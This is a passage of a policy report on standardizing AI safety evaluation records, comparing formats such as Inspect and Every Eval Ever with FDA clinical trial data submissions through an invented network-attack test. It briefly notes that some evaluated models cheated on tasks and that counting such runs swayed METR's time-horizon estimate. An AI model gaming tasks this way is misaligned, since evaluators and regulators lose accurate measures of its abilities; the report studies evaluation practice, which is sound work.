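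The "lower is better" field is awkward for a danger test because a hacking score of 0.15 shows poor skill but suggests low risk. The schema also has no dedicated field for the 25% threshold, so the record would include the score but not the claim based on it.

The run-level file makes a record useful for regrading, and the comparison that revealed Pythia's empty HELM answers depended on this kind of file. The main record can include the file's row count and hash so that readers can detect later changes.

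Few evaluators would retype their logs, so Batzner and colleagues wrote programs that convert logs from three common harnesses. The HELM converter has to combine several files, because HELM stores its settings, outputs and scores separately. The Inspect converter can carry over the grading model's name and prompt. It can also find a more exact model name in the replies, such as a dated version of GPT-4o mini where the test configuration gave only the general name. The lm-eval-harness converter reads outputs only if the user saved them and asks for them.

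Converters also have to decide how to handle missing data. When a run from lm-eval-harness has no numeric score, the converter marks it as wrong and gives it a zero. If 40 of the 400 runs in the invented test had no score, the converted file would give a rate of 60 out of 400, or 15%, while the scored runs alone give 60 out of 360, or 16.7%. This is a bad default for a claim of low ability because it lowers the measured rate, so a reviewer should compare the converted file with the original log.

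A program checks each submission for the required fields, correct data types and permitted values, and warns of likely duplicates. It can't check whether the entries are true. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody edits it. A correction is a new record that points to the old one, and a retracted record stays in the database with a flag and the reason for the retraction.

Most settings in a record are optional. If a score for LLaMA 65B on MMLU doesn't name the harness, the validator issues a warning but accepts it. A stricter rule would have excluded most published results, and the gaps in these records are also informative. But a record that passes validation may still lack much of the information needed to rerun the evaluation.

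### What the database shows about record keeping

By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. For each format, Batzner and colleagues calculated how often certain fields were filled in, then averaged these rates across formats.

| Field | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
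| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

The 23% figure counts every format equally, so it would be the same if seven of the 31 formats always gave the temperature and the other 24 never did. Reporting looks worse when every result counts equally, and the inference platform is missing or marked unknown in more than 98% of results. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers tend to give scores in tables with few settings.

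The converters for HELM and lm-eval-harness read the temperature from the original logs, so for those harnesses the information often exists but is lost when somebody copies a score into a paper or a leaderboard. Publishing the log file along with the score would prevent that loss without extra testing. These figures therefore don't show that evaluators failed to record their settings. They also provide little evidence about tests for dangerous abilities, because the most common benchmarks in the database are general ones such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

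### OpenEval and Evaluation Cards

OpenEval, the archive behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, organizes its records by test item rather than by result. Each item has responses, and each response can have several scores. The schema stores the original item, the input the model received, the model's configuration and any tools. Having both the original item and the model's input would have shortened the argument over LLaMA's MMLU scores, because anyone could have compared the two harnesses' prompts. Every Eval Ever's run-level file can also include the reformatted input, but doesn't require it.

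In a test for dangerous capabilities, a record of both the original task and the prompt sent to the model helps a reviewer tell a bad task from a bad prompt. If the original text of task 22 includes the server's address but the scaffold cut it from the prompt, the task is sound, and a rerun with the full text may succeed.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) helps readers interpret results from Every Eval Ever by combining them with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It flags missing settings and thin documentation, and indicates who reported each score and whether different reports are comparable. It also places each score in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a particular split and metric. The hierarchy is useful because, according to July 2026 comments in EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, Every Eval Ever has no way to mark a score as an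 average over a whole suite. A model's average across languages therefore looks the same as its score in one language.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported comparable results, the developers' reports included none of these settings and the outsiders' reports included 16.6%. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

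The reproducibility flag depends mainly on five settings: temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template and reasoning. A result could therefore pass without any supporting transcripts.

### What the formats hold poorly or not at all

This table compares Inspect's reference as it stood in November 2026 with version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever, which contributors were reviewing in July. Both formats allow free-form notes, so a careful evaluator could record almost anything, but a program can't check those notes for completeness or compare them between developers.

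| Missing evidence | Inspect | Every Eval Ever 0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation history | Settings and scaffold for one test at a time | Settings for one test at a time |
| Excluded runs | Invalidated and unscored runs, with reasons | Errors in individual runs, but no list of exclusions |
| Sandbox state | Starting configuration, files and set-up script | Configuration and tool records |
| Systems of several models | Model roles, and token use for each role | One model per record |
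| Safeguards in force | Controls that the testers added | No dedicated field |
| Access restrictions | No dedicated field | A marker for private datasets |

**Elicitation history.** A tester who spends a month improving a scaffold produces dozens of logs. If the tester kept all the logs, a reviewer could use their dates, settings and scores to reconstruct much of the sequence, but not how many hours the staff worked or when they decided to stop. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and commitments made before testing out of the cards' fields because evaluators rarely publish any trace of them. They would put these in linked systems such as preregistration.

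Inspect keeps the best record of excluded runs. When someone invalidates a run through its functions, the log records a name and a time, and a reason if they give one. If a test fails and the tester retries it, Inspect writes a new file and keeps the old one. But a reader can't tell from one log whether others exist, such as logs from a repeat of the whole test.

Inspect records how the agent's sandbox machine started out and the events that followed. It also saves the scaffold's stored data at the end, but the reference lists no field for a copy of the machine's disk. A reviewer could therefore miss a file that the agent changed without printing it.

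**Systems of several models.** Inspect lets testers assign different models to roles such as agent and grader. The EvalEval Coalition plans to support multi-model systems in Every Eval Ever once it has made the schema more modular. OpenEval links each response to exactly one model. ATIF's links between transcripts suit a lead agent with subagents better than they suit the Hugging Face attack, which used a shared message board.

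**Safeguards in force.** Inspect has fields for the testers' own controls, such as rules for approving tool calls. A filter on the developer's servers may show up only as a refusal or an error message. Inspect does record when another model answered a request in place of the one being tested, which is one way a service can change what the testers are measuring.

**Access restrictions.** Neither format has fields for who may read a record, what the developer removed, or why. In Every Eval Ever, a record with a missing prompt looks the same whether the evaluator withheld the prompt because it was dangerous or a trade secret, or simply lost it.

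## Clinical trial data standards as a model for AI submissions

The AI laws in the EU, New York and California don't tell developers which file format to use. In contrast, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send its trial records to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in tables with an approved layout, which the agency's reviewers can use to redo the company's calculations. Like an AI safety evaluation, a drug trial turns many individual records into a few figures, so its data package is a useful model for AI submissions.

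### What a drug company sends

Most of the layouts come from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) explains how companies should use them. The details here come from that December edition. A newer one, FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026), came out in June. A submission has these main parts:

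- The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) sets the layout of the tables that hold what the trial's staff observed. Each table covers one subject, such as demographics, side effects or laboratory results.
- The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) sets the layout of the tables that feed the statistics. Companies derive them from the SDTM tables and add calculated values, such as a flag for the patients that an analysis includes.
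- Define-XML is the file format for the data dictionary, which gives the meaning, permitted values and origin of every variable.
- Controlled terminology is a set of fixed word lists that outside organizations maintain. MedDRA, for example, supplies the terms for side effects.
- The annotated case report form is a copy of the form that clinic staff filled in for each patient, marked to show which variable each box feeds.
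- The source code produces the analysis tables and the figures behind the main results.
- Two reviewer's guides, one for each set of tables, explain anything unusual in the data.

The FDA calls the data dictionary "arguably the most important part" of the electronic data, and complains that companies often document it poorly.

Fixed word lists matter because a program, unlike a person, can't tell that "Hematocrit = 44" and "Hct = 44" mean the same thing. The agency also wants tables to keep related values together. Its example is a patient whose blood pressure is 90 lying down and 110 standing up, which it describes as a drop of 20. That is actually a rise, and readers can catch the error only because the table gives the values along with the interpretation.

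When a submission arrives, FDA's software looks for a small table summarizing the trial and reads the start date from it. If the trial began after the standards became compulsory, the software also checks for certain basic files. FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021) lists these as the demographics table, the analysis table with one row per patient, and the data dictionary. A serious error stops the submission from going further. Reviewers can then apply a longer set of rules that test whether the data will support an analysis. Companies can run these rules on their own data first, and should fix any problems they find or explain them in a reviewer's guide.

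### From one percentage back to a patient

Suppose a study report states that 6% of the 200 patients on a new drug had a serious side effect. A reviewer can trace that figure in four steps:

1. The source code shows that the 6% is a count of patients in the side-effect analysis table, divided by 200. It counts each patient once, however many serious events that patient had.
2. The analysis table has 15 rows for serious events, which belong to 12 patients. The data dictionary explains how the company derived each column.
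3. The reviewer picks one of the 12 and uses the patient's identifier to find the matching row in the SDTM table. It gives the event's name and dates, and the reason the doctor rated it serious, such as a stay in hospital.
4. The annotated form shows which boxes the clinic filled in to produce that row.

The clinic's own notes stay at the clinic. The FDA inspects some trial sites, and its reviewers use a table of departures from the trial's plan to help choose which ones.

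Links between trial records break easily. The FDA has received applications in which a patient's identifier had extra zeros in some tables, so a program couldn't match the records. Mistakes with identifiers are common, and companies often have to resubmit their data. The agency also reports that companies frequently leave out why an adverse event counted as serious, even when the clinic recorded the reason.

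### Twelve years from standard to requirement

Version 1.0 of CDISC's *Study Data Tabulation Model* is dated June 25, 2004. According to Contract Pharma, a trade publication, the FDA had tested a draft with drug companies early that year, and two rounds of public comment followed. In July the FDA adopted the format for voluntary use. Lester Crawford, who then led the agency, said that its reviewers spent "far too much valuable time simply reorganizing large amounts of data" (Kubick, 2013, *FDA Announces Intent to Require CDISC Standards*). The agency then looked for companies to join a further pilot, according to FDAnews' *FDA Seeks Participants for Pilot Project on Trial Data Submissions*.

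Making the format compulsory took much longer. The government had listed a plan for a binding rule by December 2004, but the FDA did not release draft guidance on standardized data until February 17, 2012 (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Standardizing Electronic Submission of Study Data*). The FDA published the final version in December 2014. It applied to drug applications with trials that started after December 17, 2016, and a year later to requests to begin testing a commercial drug in people.

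FDA guidance is normally nonbinding, but Congress authorized the agency to require a format starting at least two years after publishing it. The agency may now refuse to file an application whose data don't conform, which means it won't review the application. The FDA doesn't waive the requirement to use a supported standard, though a company can ask to use an older version of one.

Slides from the agency's *eCTD Study Data Standards Webinar* (2016) state that it could refuse submissions for breaking the standards but didn't wish to, and would set up a separate rejection process. A company can fix a missing file in days, whereas a formal refusal is a serious setback for a drug.

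Drug companies have asked for more time to adopt new versions of the data standards. The FDA's draft guidance gave them 12 months and the final guidance gave them 18, though some had wanted 24, according to FDAnews' *Final Guidances Clarify eSubmission Expectations for Applications Study Data*. The 2021 guidance went back to 12 months, but that period starts only on the March 15 after the announcement.

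The standards also need constant upkeep. In 2025 the FDA assessed 17 data models, technical documents and word lists, and updated its own instructions twice, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Annual Assessment 2025* (2026). In *SDTMIG v4.0*, Kelly (2026) warns companies to prepare now for a major revision that reorganizes variables and drops one of them. Kelly works for a vendor in this business, but the list of changes is long enough to justify the warning.

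### The AI counterparts

In an AI safety test, the model corresponds to the drug, each task to a patient, and the ten runs of a task to ten visits by that patient. A trial in which 40 patients make ten visits each has 40 patients, not 400. Similarly, if the runs of each task tend to end the same way, treating all 400 runs as independent makes the interval around the invented 15% too narrow.

| Trial submission | AI counterpart | What exists now |
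|---|---|---|
| Case report form | Transcript and final state of the machine | Inspect logs and ATIF files hold transcripts |
| SDTM tables | Table with one row per run | Every Eval Ever's optional run-level file, and tables from Inspect |
| ADaM tables | Table with one row per task, and flags for the runs that count | Each evaluator's own layout |
| Define-XML | Data dictionary | The published field lists of Inspect, Every Eval Ever and OpenEval |
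| Controlled terminology | Shared terms for refusals, cheating and crashes | Each evaluator's own definitions |
| Trial summary table | Test plan: checkpoint, settings, number of runs, threshold | Settings in the log, but rarely the threshold |
| Table of departures from the plan | List of changed limits and repeated runs | Inspect records many such changes |
| Source code | Analysis script and grading code | Public for some benchmarks |
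| Reviewer's guides | Reviewer's guide | Parts of a good model report |
| Automated checks | Program that tests files for required fields | Every Eval Ever has one, but developers needn't pass it |

Several published AI proposals already supply parts of a submission standard. Batzner and colleagues provide a shared record and a program that checks it, the OpenEval researchers argue for releasing a score for every item, and McCaslin and colleagues list what a report should explain. All three groups designed their work for published results. A regulator would need these parts in one package that also covers failed and repeated runs.

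The elicitation log has no close match in a trial submission. The closest equivalent is dose-finding work, but drug companies look for a dose that is safe and effective, while testers of a dangerous ability look for the strongest effect they can get.

### A package for the invented test

The developer in the invented network-attack test could submit this folder:

```text
plan.json         checkpoint hash, settings, 40 tasks, 10 runs each, 25% threshold
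runs.csv          one row for every run that started
tasks.csv         one row per task, with its success rate
transcripts/      one file per run
grading/          answer keys and grading code
analysis.py       builds tasks.csv, then the 15% and its interval
dictionary.json   meaning, permitted values and origin of every column
elicitation.csv   one row per change to the prompts, tools or scaffold
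guide.pdf         reviewer's guide
```

Suppose machine failures ended 12 runs and the developer repeated them. The table of runs then has 412 rows, of which 400 count towards the score. Three of them might look like this:

| Run | Task | Attempt | How it ended | Success | Counted | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | 22 | 7 | Token limit | 0 | Yes | |
| 218 | 22 | 8 | Machine failure | | No | Repeated as run 401 |
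| 401 | 22 | 8 | Correct flag | 1 | Yes | Repeat of run 218 |

Clinical trials provide a precedent for keeping failed evaluation runs in the results table. The FDA wants a row for every blood sample that the company planned to analyze for drug levels, with a reason if there is no result. It also wants a record of every scheduled visit, whether or not it took place. Patients who were due to get a drug but never took it stay in the demographics table, with the column for actual treatment left blank.

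The data dictionary would define "Counted" with a rule such as "No if the machine failed before the run ended, otherwise yes; set by the analysis script from the column 'How it ended', without using the grade." A reviewer could check all 412 rows against that rule in seconds and see whether the developer had discarded a run for some other reason.

The reviewer can trace the 15% to a transcript in the same way as the 6% to the patient. They run the script and get 40 task rates, which average 15%. The row for task 22 leads to its runs, including run 217, whose transcript shows that the model ran out of tokens after 212 turns.

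The reviewer's guide could be a few pages long. In it, the developer would explain the 12 repeated runs, describe how the tested checkpoint differs from the released one, give the error rate of any language model that assigned labels, and list what the submission leaves out. When the tables omit something the clinic recorded, drug companies mark its box on the annotated form "NOT SUBMITTED" and give the reason in the guide. An AI developer could do the same for the text of a dangerous task, and name the official or panel that holds it.

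### What carries over

Crawford complained that reviewers spent their time reorganizing data, and researchers who compare AI results from several sources have the same problem. Programs can already convert logs from several harnesses, so developers wouldn't have to rebuild their testing software to meet a standard.

Many drug companies had old trials in their own layouts, and the FDA says reviewers found tracing results through the converted data one of the most troublesome parts of the job. It lists eight problems with converting the observations and the analysis tables separately, and six with converting the observations first and building the analysis tables from them. An AI developer should likewise convert its logs into the table of runs first, then calculate the headline figure from that table. If the figure comes from other software, it may not match the table, and nobody will be able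 to trace the difference.

The agency also asks for a report on each conversion that lists any unsolved problems. Such a report would have to mention, for example, that a converter records a score of zero for runs that had no score.

### Where trials are a poor guide

In the FDA's example timetable, a standards body like CDISC releases a new standard in February 2024, but companies only have to use it for studies that start after March 15, 2028. AI testing methods can go out of date within months, and tools already use at least three versions of ATIF.

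The FDA splits its data requirements across several documents so that some can change more often than others. The law lets the agency set a format, binding guidance requires companies to follow a catalog of standards, and the catalog specifies the versions. The detailed instructions are not binding, and the agency has issued more than 35 versions of them since January 2014. Companies can add their own tables when nothing in the standard fits, and CDISC publishes extensions for particular diseases, such as malaria and influenza. An AI standard could similarly have a small core that rarely changes, with extensions for hacking or biology. The core could include a row for every run, which would still make sense after the scaffolds of 2026 are obsolete.

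**Free text.** Clinic staff reduce a patient's visit to short coded entries before the data reaches the FDA. Under the agency's instructions for animal studies, a text value shouldn't exceed 200 characters unless the standard gives another maximum. A run of 2.5 million tokens is about 10 million characters, which would fill 50,000 such values. Total size is less of a problem, because the 400 invented transcripts come to about 4 gigabytes, which is under the FDA's 5-gigabyte limit for a single dataset.

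A practical AI submission would keep transcripts as separate files and standardize the table that points to them. Trials do something similar with medical images, where the tables hold a specialist's reading of the scan, but readings can be missing or wrong. The FDA found that about 10% of scans in past prostate cancer data weren't readable for bone lesions, and it recommends a column recording whether each scan was readable. A label such as "refused" is also an interpretation, so the reviewer still needs the transcript.

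The FDA accepts clinical trial data in openly documented formats that don't depend on one vendor's software, asks for source code as plain text, and refuses Windows executable files. An AI developer could meet the same conditions for its scores, settings and transcripts. Regrading a software task is harder than reviewing trial data because it may require the exact container image. That image can be large, can depend on outside services that have since changed, and in a hacking test may contain working attacks. A standard could require the developer to provide a plain-text copy of every patch and test result, and to keep the container for a fixed period in case a reviewer asks for it.

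Sending trial data to the FDA doesn't make them public, and a common format for AI submissions wouldn't require dangerous content to be published either. A field for access level could direct each file to the right disclosure tier. A country would still need an institution with a secure room and reviewers with the right clearance, and without one it would get the score table but not the transcripts.

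MedDRA, the shared dictionary for coding side effects in clinical trials, works because drug companies don't write their own entries, whereas AI evaluators write their own definitions. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating runs, and evaluators could also disagree about which runs involved cheating. When labeling refusals, judges have mislabeled answers that declined a request and then offered a legal alternative.

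Clinical trials have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In some trials, experts rule on doubtful cases, and the FDA says no standard yet exists for recording their rulings. It asks companies only to keep those rulings distinguishable from the original data. AI developers could follow that rule now by recording the original grade, the revised grade, who or what revised it, and the written definition used for the revision. Reviewers could then apply their own definition.

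The FDA has leverage because a company can't sell a new drug without its approval. None of the AI laws described earlier requires an official to approve the test data before a release. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it can demand documents and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The AI Office could ask signatories of the code of practice to send their random samples in a common format. New York's new office could consider something similar, and a conference could reject a paper that lacks the files.

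Voluntary use of a standard might achieve a lot, as it did with trial data after 2004, but developers with embarrassing records have the least reason to submit them. A standard without a deadline would therefore probably miss the claims that most need checking.

### The risk of box-ticking

A developer could fill in every required field and still have run a poor test. The FDA's automatic checks look for particular files with particular labels, so they can't show that a trial was well designed. The FDA warns that data meeting the published criteria may still be inadequate. The international network of government AI testers has the same worry about rigid templates.

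Checks that use the data are harder to pass with empty compliance. A program could run the developer's script and reject the package if it doesn't reproduce the 15%, if a run number is missing from the sequence, or if a transcript's hash doesn't match the table. A package that passes should then go to a human reviewer, who would still have to judge whether the 40 tasks resemble real attacks and whether the developer tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

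The format might also narrow what reviewers look at, since they would tend to start with the columns they have. The reviewer's guide helps a little because the developer can describe oddities there, but giving reviewers the right to pick transcripts at random helps more.

### Which parts are ready

The table of runs, test plan, data dictionary, analysis script and automatic checks could become standard now. Inspect already records nearly everything the table of runs needs, and other harnesses could supply most of the same facts. Standardizing all five requires agreement on names and units, which is tedious but doesn't depend on unsolved research. The reviewer's guide needs only a template.

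A standard could also allow incomplete records. According to FDA (2016), the agency didn't make companies convert data from trials that started before its deadline. When companies submit certain older datasets, it accepts a tiny summary table that gives the trial's start date. For an old safety test, an AI developer might file one page with the model's name, the date, the number of runs and a list of the records it no longer has. After a set date, new tests would need the whole package. An AI version of the FDA's pilot could cover one model release from each of a few developers, and government testers would try to recompute every headline figure from the files alone.

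Labels such as "refusal" and "cheating" need more work before they enter a standard. Refusals are the best place to start, because evaluators already have search phrases and scanners for them. Two teams could label the same transcripts using one written definition, and the term would be ready once they agreed on most transcripts and did so more often than expected by chance. Cheating will take longer to define because what counts depends on the rules of each task. "Tested without safeguards" also needs a definition that includes how often the model still refused.

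Scores, token budgets and dates in the elicitation log are easy to standardize, but staff hours are not, since ten hours from an expert hacker and ten from a newcomer aren't equivalent. A fixed list of skill levels would help, though developers would have a reason to overstate their staff's skill.

Records of live environments may remain hard to standardize for years. An agent that browses the internet or works with hundreds of other agents leaves traces on machines the developer doesn't control, and a standard file format can't recover data that nobody recorded. For these tests, the standard could call for the developer to list the outside systems the agents reached and state which of them kept logs.
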